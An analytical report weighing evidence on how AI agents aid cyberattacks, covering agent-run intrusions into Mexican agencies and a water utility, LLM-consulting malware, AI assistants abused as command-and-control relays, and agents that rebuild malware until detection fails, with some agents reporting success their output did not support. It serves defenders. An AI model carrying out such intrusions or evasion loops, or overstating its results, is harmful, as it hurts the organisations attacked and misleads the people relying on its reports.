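The operator wrote 11% of the text in the logs, and the agent wrote the other 89%. TrendAI introduces its findings by saying that the operator did "just 11% of the work himself", but the figure measures only his share of the text. TrendAI also says that the agent wrote twelve times as many words as the operator, but 89 divided by 11 is only about eight.

The amount of text is a poor measure of work because agents explain each step, print whole files and repeat error messages. If the operator had told the agent to be brief, its share of the text would have fallen, but not its share of the work. In the final repair, the operator shut down a server, which brought the machines back but added almost nothing to the word count. The word count also doesn't reflect the decision to target a dental clinic.

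TrendAI also credits the agent with 80% of the architectural design, 90% of the diagnosis and debugging, and all of the coding and command execution. TrendAI doesn't explain how it arrived at these percentages, and the claim that the agent executed every command seems inconsistent with the operator shutting down the old server.

### Years of experience or a day's work

According to TrendAI, running an operation like this before AI required hiring somebody with "years of specialized experience". In the same report, TrendAI describes the code as straightforward and says an experienced developer could write it within a day.

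The two statements are compatible, since it takes years to become a developer who can do this in a day. But they imply very different amounts of uplift. An experienced developer saves a day, while somebody who can't program no longer needs to hire a developer. It isn't clear which description fits bandcampro, who was running a working botnet before the migration, though TrendAI doesn't say who built it.

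Neither statement takes into account that the operator could have downloaded a free framework or rented malware as a service, either of which would probably have been better than what the agent produced. The agent's implant used names that imitated ordinary Windows software, but its code was not obfuscated. It also checked in at a fixed interval, the pattern that RITA and similar tools detect most easily.

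The repairs are stronger evidence of uplift. Sliver would have given the operator a better implant, but it wouldn't have revealed that a relay company was splitting the traffic between two servers. A beginner without an agent might have spent days on that fault or given up. TrendAI also argues that such short guides make servers disposable, which matters mostly for takedowns.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

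In a larger campaign, an agent worked inside victims' networks. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government agencies and copy their records. Researchers at Gambit Security announced the breach on 24 February, and a technical report followed on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

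Gambit recovered the attacker's records from rented servers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports a total of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, and describes a single operator attacking nine agencies. Live Science refers to a small group of attackers. Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026) counts ten agencies and a financial institution.

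Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. But TrendAI, like Gambit, has seen the attacker's records. *Vibe Hacking*, TrendAI's paper, draws on a command server that the attacker had left exposed, which held conversations with the agent. These conversations show intrusions into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. The records are good evidence of how the attacker worked, but they don't show exactly how much data each agency lost.

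The attacker used ordinary scanners to find vulnerable public servers and left a web tunnel script on them. The agent used that script to install a backdoor or Chisel, which gave it a proxy inside the victim's network. It could then log in to internal servers from the attacker's side, read errors and try again, much as it would on its own machine.

| Part of the attack | What existing tools did | What the agent did |
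|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Scanners found vulnerable servers | Wrote scripts to exploit the flaws |
| Tunnelling | Neo-reGeorg and Chisel carried the traffic | Installed Chisel and connected it to the attacker's server |
| Exploring | SSH gave access to internal machines | Read logs and settings files, and wrote scripts to scan the network |
| Gaining more access | CrackMapExec and Impacket tested passwords | Supplied passwords it had found, and tried known flaws in the operating system |
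| Taking data | Database software made backup copies | Searched the databases and downloaded the copies |

Well-known public tools carried most of the traffic in this campaign. The agent connected them and, most importantly, read files. A settings file on a web server may contain a database's address and password, but an intruder has to find the right line among thousands. TrendAI judges that this used to take a long manual review and that an agent can do it almost immediately.

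The attacker also deployed a custom backdoor that could run commands, connect to other internal servers and tunnel traffic. TrendAI thinks a model probably helped write it, because the comments in its code record the changes from one version to the next.

### From a basic controller to a full framework in two days

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers one victim of the same campaign, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, studied more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them scripts that a model had written.

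One command-and-control framework went from a basic web-based controller to what Dragos calls "production-grade" software within two days. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for use after a break-in, with 49 modules, based on published techniques, for tasks such as collecting passwords and searching databases. Claude revised the program during the intrusion when something failed or the attacker needed a new feature.

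Dragos estimates that such development would traditionally take days or weeks. As with VoidLink, this is an expert's judgement, not a comparison with a human team, and the attacker could have installed a free framework on the first day. But the agent adapted its tools to each network as it learned more, which matters for an attacker who can't program, because a downloaded framework can't adapt itself.

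### What the human decided

The attacker supervised the agent closely. According to TrendAI, they used it mainly as an assistant, interrupting and correcting it whenever it went in the wrong direction. Check Point's totals fit this description, averaging about five commands per prompt and roughly 20 prompts a day over seven weeks. The number of commands per prompt probably varied a lot, since some prompts may have led to none and others to dozens.

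The attacker also kept a folder for each victim and told the agent to write down what it had done and found. A new session could read these notes and continue the unfinished work, so the whole operation didn't have to fit in a single session. This avoided the problem that defeated bandcampro's longer attack.

A custom program fed GPT-4.1 data from more than 300 compromised servers, and the model produced nearly 2,600 structured reports, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. The attacker used these reports to brief new Claude sessions.

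One model's analysis therefore helped to set the other's tasks. The attacker probably didn't check all of it closely, since reading 2,600 reports in seven weeks would mean more than 50 a day. Sela says AI cut the time to understand unfamiliar systems from days or weeks to hours. That seems plausible for the reading, where one person without AI would have fallen furthest behind.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators gave the agents more freedom and spent less effort correcting individual steps. MITRE ATT&CK records that they divided the attacks on about 30 organisations into separate tasks and had Claude Code carry these out using dedicated servers. Claude then summarised the data it had collected, and a person reviewed and approved the summary before the data left the victim's network.

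Other attackers keep the agent further from their victims. Check Point describes Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into websites on a large scale, with more than 900 confirmed victims. The scanner itself broke into the sites, while its operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, fix faults, improve the collection of stolen data and pick out the most valuable access. The agent's work was closer to maintenance, which could help an attacker even if the agent never sent a command to a victim's machine.

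### Trial and error on victims' machines

Retrying doesn't help an agent when there is no weakness to find. At the water utility, Claude came across a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, and recognised its importance without being told to look for such systems. It researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial side. TrendAI saw other intrusions stop because the agent could find no route from the first machine to the rest of a well-configured network.

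Repeated attempts can also be clumsy. A group that Unit 42 followed attacked Brazil's financial sector in early 2026 and tried to install nine versions of SockTz, a tunnelling tool, in two hours. The attackers downloaded the first eight from a hacked website and, when those apparently failed to connect, fetched the ninth from their own server. In a related Mexican campaign, attackers failed several times to copy Windows password files, and worked through a series of numbered scripts before adding a check that they had permission to write to the folder.

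Unit 42 attributes this pattern to language models, partly because the files are numbered and script names include words such as "creative" and "careful". That is weak evidence by itself, because people also number their scripts and the attackers may have had all nine versions of SockTz ready before they began. TrendAI found better evidence in attacks on Brazilian financial organisations that used the same tool, where some scripts contained a model's reasoning about what to do next.

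A victim with good monitoring should notice nine failed installations in an afternoon. But Check Point reports that none of the operations in its digest came to light through the victims' own defences. They became known because the attackers exposed their servers or an AI company noticed the activity. This may reflect which cases get published as much as how well victims detect intruders. A company that stops an intruder on the first afternoon has little reason to publish a report, and often can't tell that the intruder was using AI.

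### ToxNetV2

The attackers in Patriot Bait and the Mexican breach used general-purpose agents, but Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, describes a botnet with a language model built into its control software. The same program can run as an ordinary bot or as the controller, and only the controller uses the model. Ordinary bots scan, spread and carry out network attacks with conventional code.

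The controller collects figures about the botnet and its own machine, including running processes, memory and disk use. It sends them to the model GLM-5.2 through a hosting service from NVIDIA. The model's reply can contain proposed actions in a fixed format, which the controller extracts and queues. When the operator approves, the controller carries out everything in the queue and clears it. The actions can include running commands, writing files, logging in to other machines and compiling programs.

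A few minor actions, such as writing to a log, need no approval. The operator can also ask the model questions directly, but the controller never turns the answers into actions.

Much of this resembles ordinary system administration. Companies already use monitoring software that collects the same figures and warns when a disk is nearly full. The model also proposes a fix, which could help an operator who doesn't know how to respond. The operator's approval is a fairly weak check, though, because one approval covers every action in the queue, and an operator who needs the model's advice may not be able to spot a bad proposal.

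Joe Security analysed the program itself, so its account is reliable on what the controller can do, but it can't show how good the model's proposals were or how often an operator accepted them. Patriot Bait's logs are better evidence of practical help, even though its software was simpler.

### Minutes against days

None of these cases had a comparison group. Janjusevic, Baron Garcia and Kazerounian (2025) tried to provide one in *Hiding in the AI Traffic*. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the security company Vectra AI, built an agent-based command-and-control system and ran it in a simulated company network. They compared it with a human operator with the same objectives who controlled implants by hand, as in a typical exercise with Cobalt Strike or Metasploit.

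The agent needed one general instruction, while the human needed more than 200 separate commands. The results list the human's time only as "Days". The accompanying text says the task "typically requires days of manual effort", which sounds more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. The evaluation doesn't give the number of participants, their experience or the hours they worked. The paper also gives different times for the agent: under 15 minutes and under 30 minutes in the evaluation, and under an hour in the introduction.

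The human's time would depend heavily on how often the implants checked in, which the evaluation doesn't specify. If each of 200 commands depended on the result of the one before, the waiting would add up to about 17 minutes with check-ins every five seconds, or more than eight days with hourly check-ins.

The researchers attribute much of the speed to removing this wait, and the rest to working on several machines at once. Their system differed from the baseline in both its communication channel and its use of AI, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A fairer test would give both sides the same channel, time several skilled operators and repeat each run.

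The paper also describes an exercise in which colleagues tried to detect the agent, but it has a placeholder where the results should be. Gaps like this make it unwise to quote "minutes instead of days" as a measured speed-up. The difference between one instruction and 200 commands is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the check-in interval and it matches how bandcampro ran the clinic's computers.

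The agent sometimes pursued dead ends because the model had invented facts, but it usually recovered quickly. Janjusevic and colleagues write that a skilled operator still has to interpret complex networks and tune the system, but they expect operators to need less skill as the tools improve. They built their agent in 2025, and the models available by late 2026 are considerably more capable, so its failures are a poor guide to the mistakes an attacker's agent would make now.

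## AI services used as a channel between attacker and victim

The agent that Janjusevic and colleagues describe in *Hiding in the AI Traffic* was also meant to hide its communications among ordinary traffic to AI services. Many companies now let their computers contact services such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, so an implant that contacts the same services may go unnoticed.

Attackers can use an AI service as a relay that stores or forwards messages between them and the implant, without a model having to interpret the messages. They can also have the implant describe the infected machine to a model and let the model choose the next action. Or they can use AI traffic as cover, because a company's own agents send automated requests all day and a harmful request may look much like the others. The term "AI-powered malware" can therefore refer to any of these uses, but the model provides uplift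 only when it chooses the actions.

### Trusted services as relays

Attackers were using trusted web services as relays long before ChatGPT. Suppose the clerk's company blocks unfamiliar websites but allows a popular file-sharing service. The attacker opens an account there and saves an order in a file. The implant reads the file, carries out the order and saves the output to the same account for the attacker to collect. The attacker and the implant never connect to each other directly, and the company's records show only visits to the file-sharing service.

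Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) names Gmail, Dropbox and Notion as services attackers have used this way. The usual drawback for the attacker is that the provider can cut off the implant's commands by closing the account or revoking the API key, a secret code that identifies a customer's program to the service.

Intruders did the same with OpenAI in a real attack. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that incident responders at the company found in July 2025, in a network where the intruders had already spent several months, apparently for long-term espionage. The backdoor collected encrypted commands from an OpenAI account, ran them on the victim's machine and left the encrypted results in the same account. It used the Assistants API, a developer service for building chat assistants, only to store and pass on messages.

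OpenAI and Microsoft investigated together and found that the account had made a limited number of API calls and had never used a model. AI therefore contributed nothing to SesameOp's operation, by the definition of uplift in the first section. The intruders could have stored the same messages with any other online service. Using OpenAI's service gave them an address that the victim's network allowed.

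OpenAI disabled the key and the account. There was nothing to patch, because SesameOp didn't exploit a flaw. The intruders would have had to rewrite the backdoor anyway when OpenAI retired the Assistants API, which was scheduled for August 2026. The account also put them at risk, because SesameOp filed its messages under the names of infected machines, and anyone who could inspect the account would have had at least a partial list of victims. An attacker's own server holds a similar list, but investigators usually see it only if they seize the server or the attacker leaves it exposed.

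### A relay without an account

Check Point Research showed in February 2026 that an attacker might not need an account. Some AI assistants can visit a web page on request and report what it contains. The researchers wrote a test program that used this feature of Grok and Microsoft Copilot to exchange messages with a website they controlled, disguised as a Siamese cat fan club. A company watching its own network would have seen a connection to the assistant but not to the website. As a harmless test, the researchers used the channel to make the program open the Windows calculator.

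Copilot and Grok both accepted visitors who hadn't logged in, so the providers had no key to revoke or account to close. A provider can still change the feature being abused, which can close the route for every attacker who relies on it, while revoking a key stops only one. Check Point reported its findings to Microsoft and to xAI, which develops Grok. According to Check Point's *Using AI for Covert Command and Control Channels*, Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages.

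Gontarek (2026), in *Asystenci AI jako ukryte kanały dla malware*, instead links Microsoft's response to new administrative controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January. Those controls would help a company manage its employees' use of Copilot, but they probably wouldn't affect the demonstrated method, which relied on anonymous access to the public website. Gontarek also notes that researchers had not yet seen the method in a real campaign.

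The attacker still has to run a website, and its address passes through the AI provider's systems. The provider can block that address, and the hosting company can take the site down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Assistants Used as Covert Command-and-Control Relays*, Check Point regards the problem as abuse of a service rather than a software flaw. That makes it hard to remove completely, because developers intend these assistants to read web pages for anonymous visitors.

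AI services add fairly little as relays compared with Gmail or Dropbox. They matter most in companies that block personal email and file sharing but let everyone use a chatbot. Like popular email services, they also weaken the two tests that defenders use to shorten a list of suspected beacons, because thousands of computers may contact the same service and may have done so for years. Their main novelty was anonymous access, which depends on a feature that the provider can restrict.

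### Malware that consults a model

LAMEHUG was an early real case of malware that obtained commands from a language model. It used a version of Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting service Hugging Face. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that Ukraine's computer emergency response team linked LAMEHUG to a phishing campaign in July 2025.

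CLOSEDQUORUM cannot receive orders from a person once it is running. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as a Windows implant that tries to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It asks up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose its next action and carries out the one with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the few actions available: stealing data, hiding code inside another program, arranging to survive a restart, and moving to other machines. The last option did nothing in the sample Cisco Talos examined.

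DeepSeek breaks ties, which gives it much more influence than one vote in four suggests. When all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice wins if one other model agrees with it, because the remaining two can at best force a tie. Its choice also wins if all four disagree, so the others can overrule it only if at least two of them agree on an alternative and none agrees with DeepSeek. The panel's main benefit is probably reliability, since the implant can continue when one service is down or one model refuses. If every model fails, the implant waits and tries again.

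It is unclear what the models' judgement adds. The "steal" action starts three theft functions at once, which an ordinary password stealer can do immediately without a model. A fixed list of rules could also choose among four actions. Seven months earlier, Check Point Research judged that such malware was still mostly experimental, inconsistent or easy to replicate with conventional logic. It expected models to be more useful for sorting through stolen data and picking out valuable victims, where fixed rules work less well.

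Fetterman instead attributes the gain to what he calls "effort displacement". An operator who has infected hundreds of machines can attend to only a few at a time and has to sleep, while an implant that makes its own decisions can keep working on all of them. This would help substantially with complicated intrusions, which require many different decisions, but CLOSEDQUORUM's short list of actions suits simple theft, which automation already handled well.

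Talos has not confirmed that anyone used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. It connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about credit-card fraud, which suggests a criminal purpose. The publicly distributed version contained placeholder API keys, so Talos could work out the decision process from the code but couldn't watch a complete run. The AI providers also had no working keys from that version to revoke.

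Other malware gives the model a smaller role. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that uses Grok to choose from predefined actions for staying on infected machines. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a framework with its own encrypted command channel and several backup servers. Its operator can also send a question to OpenAI through the infected machine, for example to analyse stolen data, and the implant returns the answer to the operator's panel. The operator would keep control of the machine without OpenAI's service.

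Talos found a live NIK C2 server and concluded with moderate confidence that the framework is more than a demonstration. Raghuprasad argues that the framework removes the delay between collecting data and exploiting it, a delay that used to give defenders time to react. An operator could remove much of the same delay by sending the stolen data to a model from their own computer. Routing the request through the victim's machine mainly changes where it appears to come from, and it leaves a record on the victim's network. The command channel may also be conspicuous, because the implant checks for commands every 250 milliseconds when its main connection fails.

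Malware that queries a model still seems to be rare. Fetterman told reporters that he had expected a boom after LAMEHUG, but about a year later he could find only around nine named families, some of them research demonstrations. TechSpot reports that he has since found about 20 more samples. Arctic Wolf's survey found far more files with traces of AI in their code. The two searches used different methods, but the gap suggests that attackers use models far more often to write malware than to direct it.

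### What dependence on a provider costs

An attacker who relies on a commercial AI service gives the provider some control over the attack. The provider may refuse requests, limit how many the implant can send, or return an answer in a form the implant can't use. It also keeps records that may lead to the account holder. Decipher quotes Fetterman as saying that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations".

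| Arrangement | What the attacker gains | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Messages stored in an account with an AI company | An address that many firewalls allow | The provider can examine and close the account |
| Messages passed through a public assistant | No account to close | The provider can change the feature; the attacker still needs a website |
| A commercial model chooses the next action | Decisions at any hour without an operator | Refusals, usage limits and a key that investigators can trace |
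| A model inside the implant | No contact with a provider | A huge file that needs a lot of computing power |
| A model on the attacker's own server | No provider to refuse or keep records | The victim's machine contacts an unfamiliar address again |

Useful models are so large that they are hard to hide inside an implant. The Qwen model that LAMEHUG queried has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 16 gigabytes, almost a thousand times as much as CLOSEDQUORUM's 16.4 megabytes. Smaller models would usually make worse decisions. Check Point Research therefore expects most attackers to prefer a model they can reach over the network.

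An implant that contacts a commercial model must contain or obtain the means to do so. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a free toolkit that searches for the traces this leaves, such as prompts, the addresses of AI providers and API key prefixes. CAIRN works from descriptions of files, so analysts don't have to run the malware. A key found this way can help the provider identify an account, but the account may not belong to the attacker. For example, *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that NIK C2 can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys.

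Attackers who mainly want a channel that nobody can shut down have better choices than an AI company. Cisco Talos reported in November 2026 that some malware now gets its instructions from public blockchains, which are shared records that thousands of computers keep. No single company controls these records, so there is no administrator who could close the channel, as OpenAI could by disabling SesameOp's account.

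### Does agent traffic escape detection?

Attackers might also hide their traffic among that of a company's own AI agents. Many agents reach remote tools, such as databases and file stores, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Each task can produce dozens of rapid, automated requests. If an attacker tricked an agent into sending out confidential files, the resulting traffic would look like the agent's normal traffic.

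Sohail tested how two widely used detection tools, RITA and Suricata, respond to such traffic. RITA scores the regularity of connections, while Suricata compares traffic with known malicious patterns, in this case 44,236 active rules. He simulated eleven traffic profiles, including a person browsing, ordinary background software, two kinds of command-and-control traffic and several kinds of MCP agent. He ran each profile under three conditions: with encryption, with a proxy that decrypted the traffic for inspection, and with no encryption. Each combination was run five times for 60 seconds, making 165 runs in all.

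RITA gave every profile a score of 0.0. Suricata raised no alerts except on two agent profiles without encryption, where a missing header in the test program triggered a harmless warning. The paper reports an average of 0.25 alerts per run, which can't be right for five runs because the average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2.

Sohail's experiment can't show that agents are especially hard to detect, because the two simulated command-and-control profiles also scored zero. He calls the agents' zero scores "a genuine detection gap", but attributes the profiles' zeros to RITA's minimum number of connections. In a separate check, a published recording of command-and-control traffic produced a reference score of 0.85, so RITA can recognise such traffic when it has enough data.

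The agents probably had the same problem as the controls. One profile represents an agent that thinks between requests. Its gaps are drawn from a lognormal distribution, so many are short and a few are long. If Sohail's parameters (1.5 and 0.5) have their usual meaning and the gaps are in seconds, the average gap is about 5.1 seconds. A 60-second run would then contain only about 12 requests, and fewer connections if some requests shared one.

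Sohail instead attributes the agents' scores to uneven gaps, which he says produce high skewness and a wide spread. The same parameters give quartiles of 3.20, 4.48 and 6.28 seconds, and so a Bowley skewness of:

(3.20 + 6.28 − 2 × 4.48) / (6.28 − 3.20) ≈ 0.17

That is much closer to the regular implant's score of 0 in the earlier example than to the 0.83 of the person reading the news. The explanation also can't account for the zero scored by the agent profile that sends requests at regular intervals. A score of exactly zero across such different profiles makes more sense if RITA never had enough connections to assess any of them.

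The lack of Suricata alerts is also weak evidence, because its rules match known malicious content and the simulated implants mainly copied the timing of malicious traffic. The results do show that a standard set of rules raises no alerts on MCP traffic, even when Suricata can read the traffic. Testing whether agents escape detection by RITA would require recording real agents and real implants for at least a day on a busy network, and checking that the implants score highly before drawing any conclusion about the agents.

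### Telling an approved agent from an implant

A company needs to know which AI tools it uses before it can judge whether AI traffic is suspicious. An inventory of approved agents would list the machines each agent runs on, the provider and account it uses, and the tools and data it can reach. The clerk's computer might be allowed to use a chatbot in a browser but have no approved agent, so automated requests from it would deserve attention at any hour. Gontarek recommends regular audits of which AI tools can reach the internet. The audits will also reveal tools that employees installed without asking, and the security team will need a quick way to approve or remove them.

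Logs that record which program opened each connection make the inventory more useful. Microsoft published a search that counts, for each program, how many computers connected to OpenAI's API and on how many days. An analyst can probably dismiss a coding assistant that appears on 300 developers' machines, but needs to find out why a program appears on only one machine, every day for two months.

But SesameOp loaded its code into a legitimate program, so the log would have shown that program's name. Analysts would have to notice that the program had no reason to contact OpenAI, or that it had loaded an unusual library. Combinations of behaviour can also help analysts spot malware. Talos points out that many legitimate programs contact one AI provider, but few contact several while also reading the memory where Windows keeps passwords.

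A company gets more control by having all approved agents send their requests through a gateway, which forwards them using the company's own API keys. The firewall can then block all other connections to the providers' APIs, which would have cut off SesameOp even though OpenAI was a trusted company. For chatbot websites, the company can require employees to log in with a work account, because anonymous access made Check Point Research's relay hard to shut down.

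The gateway can also inspect the requests agents send to their tools. Sohail proposes rules that parse MCP messages and flag unusual commands or large data transfers. He also suggests that agents include an identifying label in the unencrypted part of the connection set-up, so that a gateway can recognise them without decrypting the traffic. This would help sort legitimate traffic, but an implant could copy the label or leave it out, so the gateway would still have to check the sender against the inventory.

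Inspecting prompts creates privacy and security risks, because they can contain medical details, personnel disputes and trade secrets, and a gateway that stores them becomes a target. A company could reduce these risks by keeping full records only for agents that can run commands or reach sensitive data. For ordinary chatbot use, it could record only the program, account, time and size of each request.

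## How quick rebuilding affects signatures and takedowns

When a security team finds an implant, it records indicators of compromise (traces such as a file, a domain or an address) so it can search for the same intruder elsewhere. Security companies turn many of these traces into signatures, which are patterns their products recognise automatically, and send them to all their customers. A signature works only until the attacker changes whatever it matches. Some of those changes were trivial long before language models, while others took weeks, so the effect of AI depends on which traces defenders rely on.

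### What each change costs the attacker

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security researcher David Bianco ranked these traces by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. The file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is at the bottom because changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. IP addresses come next, then domains, which an attacker has to register and pay for. Above them are distinctive traces in network traffic or on a machine, and then whole tools. Behaviour is at the top because an attacker who can no longer work in a familiar way has to learn another.

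The table adapts this ranking to command and control. Bianco groups file names with the other traces on a machine, but a bare file name is about as easy to change as a hash.

| What defenders block | What the attacker has to do | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change any part of the file | Hardly at all; this was already almost free |
| File name | Rename the file | Hardly at all |
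| Address | Rent another server and point the implants to it | Somewhat; an agent can set up the server, but somebody has to pay for it |
| Domain | Register and configure another name | Somewhat; an agent can do both |
| Protocol or tool | Rewrite the implant and the server, or learn a different tool | A great deal; most of the cost was programming and practice |
| Behaviour | Find another way to reach the same goal | It varies; some goals leave few alternatives |

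AI saves attackers the most work when they have to replace a tool. Bianco reasoned that an attacker who lost one had to find or write a substitute and then learn to use it well. A model can now write the substitute, and an agent can operate it. *APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, describes how the Pakistan-based espionage group of that name began producing new variants of its malware every day. The group wrote them in uncommon programming languages, which many security products recognise less well. It also put several implants on most victims' machines, each with its own protocol, so blocking one would have left the others connected.

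Many of these programs were poorly made. One password stealer still had a placeholder where its server's address should have been, so it could never send anything. The group also kept Havoc and Cobalt Strike as backups, which suggests it didn't fully trust the new programs.

Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* that the indicators an attacker can change most easily, including signatures such as file hashes, are also the most precise. A file hash practically never matches a harmless file, whereas plenty of harmless software behaves a little like an implant. Hashes are also easy to collect and share. In January 2023, one public collection listed about 5.5 million hashes, but only about 27,000 malware families and 631 attack groups.

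Attackers also still use some existing tools. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intruder who logged in to a company's server in June 2026 with stolen credentials and ran a script that a model had apparently written for that attack. The script listed the network's users and computers, and no existing hash could have matched it. Later in the same attack, the intruder searched for shared folders with SharpShares, a known tool that a signature can detect.

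### Rebuilding until nothing is detected

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 automated the replacement of its tools. Anthropic's September 2026 report links GTG-20006 to the group other companies call Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies in the drone industry.

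The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents found what had triggered the detection, changed it and rebuilt the program, repeating this until the product no longer detected it. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use against victims. Other agents registered domains and configured the servers that sent phishing emails. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

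Once defenders learned to recognise a custom tool, groups like this used to have to pay for a new one. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted that cost back onto defenders, and that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade detections faster than defenders can develop and distribute them.

Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how long a rebuild took or how many of the new versions went unnoticed on a victim's network. Analysts who can also see the network traffic may still notice a program that passes a test against one security product. The agents' own reports of success may also be unreliable. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a similar cycle of building and testing, in which agents reported almost universal success that the recorded output didn't necessarily support. Sophos learned of that project because one of the attacker's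 machines set off alerts in its product, so testing against a product can also expose the tools to the company that makes it.

Another detail in Anthropic's account suggests that signatures still caused GTG-20006 trouble. Some of the group's malware was designed to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates, including new signatures. The group would have had little need for this if it could always rebuild its malware before the next signature arrived.

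Anthropic's narrower statement, that AI threatens defences based on "static detections alone", is easier to accept. To release a signature, a security company has to analyse the malware, check that the signature doesn't match harmless files and distribute it. If an agent can then make the signature useless with little human work, the defenders have put more work into the signature than the attacker put into evading it. This argument doesn't cover defences that look at a program's actions instead of its code.

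### Which behaviour can an attacker rewrite?

Behavioural detection looks at what a program or connection does. TrendAI recommends it against attackers like the operator of Patriot Bait, because an implant still has to contact its server repeatedly and set itself to restart after a reboot, and it often runs from an unusual folder. Huntress makes the same argument about its intruder's script. A model can write the code in many different ways, but a program that lists every user on a Windows network has to query the network for them, and defenders can record the query. The script also stood out because it tried five methods in turn to find the server that manages accounts, whereas a human programmer would probably have chosen one or two.

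The argument is strong for actions that an intruder can't do without, such as collecting orders from the server, but weaker for how the implant carries them out. A model can easily change how often the implant checks in, which folder it runs from and how it restarts. A rule that looks for a connection every five seconds describes behaviour, but an attacker can defeat it by changing one number, so in practice it is closer to a signature.

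Some attackers had this flexibility before AI. Paine and colleagues place beaconing patterns in the middle of the ranking but note that Cobalt Strike already lets its users change how their traffic looks. A model can give a custom tool similar flexibility without the work that went into Cobalt Strike.

Quick rebuilding doesn't remove the disadvantages of the alternative methods. Slower check-ins still delay the operator, and a provider can still close a channel hidden in its service. An implant that isn't set to restart with the machine leaves fewer traces, but the attacker loses access when someone switches the machine off. Forcing an attacker to change methods therefore helps defenders even if the attacker manages the change, because the new method is often slower or less reliable.

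Behavioural detection also takes staff time, because somebody has to investigate the false alarms. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes MITRE work that builds on Bianco's ranking and aims for detections that are accurate and hard to evade. Writing such rules and judging what they find both take skill. So Anthropic is partly right about the cost, even where behavioural detection works. A bank can hire more analysts when its signatures catch less, but a small clinic probably has none and depends on whatever its antivirus program blocks automatically.

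### When fast rebuilding helps most

A simple model shows how the speed of rebuilding interacts with the speed of blocking. Suppose a command server lasts D hours before defenders block it, and the attacker takes R hours to replace it. The attacker then has a working server for this share of the time:

availability = D / (D + R)

The table compares an attacker who needs a day to rebuild with one whose agent needs ten minutes. The last column is the 720 hours in a 30-day month divided by D + R.

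| Time until blocked (D) | Time to replace (R) | Availability | Servers used in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 75% | 7.5 |
| 72 hours | 10 minutes | 99.8% | 10 |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 4% | 29 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 86% | 617 |

When defenders take three days to respond, faster rebuilding increases the share of time the attacker's server is available from 75% to 99.8%, or by about a third. When they respond in an hour, it increases that share from 4% to 86%, or about 21-fold. Defenders who cut their response time from three days to an hour therefore reduce availability much less if the attacker rebuilds quickly.

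Ten minutes is optimistic for an attacker. The Patriot Bait operator had a new server running in six minutes but waited 2 hours 40 minutes for the infected machines to reconnect. If every replacement took that long, availability against the fast defenders would be 27%.

The model also applies only if the implants can find each new server. If the implant on the clerk's computer has only the address the company blocked, the attacker has to break in again, which may take weeks or fail. Attackers guard against this by giving an implant a list of addresses in advance. IBM X-Force found such lists in both of the older backdoors Hive0163 used alongside Slopoly. An attacker with a spare server running can switch to it almost immediately, with or without AI, so fast rebuilding helps most when the attacker has no spare.

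Another omission is the attacker's risk of being traced. An attacker who uses 617 servers in a month has to rent or steal them, and each one can leave a payment, account or login that investigators can follow. If an agent sets up all the servers from the same instructions, they will probably resemble each other, and defenders may learn to find the next one sooner. D would then shrink as the attacker rebuilds.

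Availability is also a poor measure of harm. In one breach that Anthropic describes, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. An intruder who needs only one uninterrupted hour to copy a database can do so even at 4% availability.

### What a takedown still achieves

In a takedown, police, security companies or hosting providers try to disable an attacker's server for all its victims, whereas a company that blocks the server protects only itself. TrendAI argues that takedowns still work but have less effect when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

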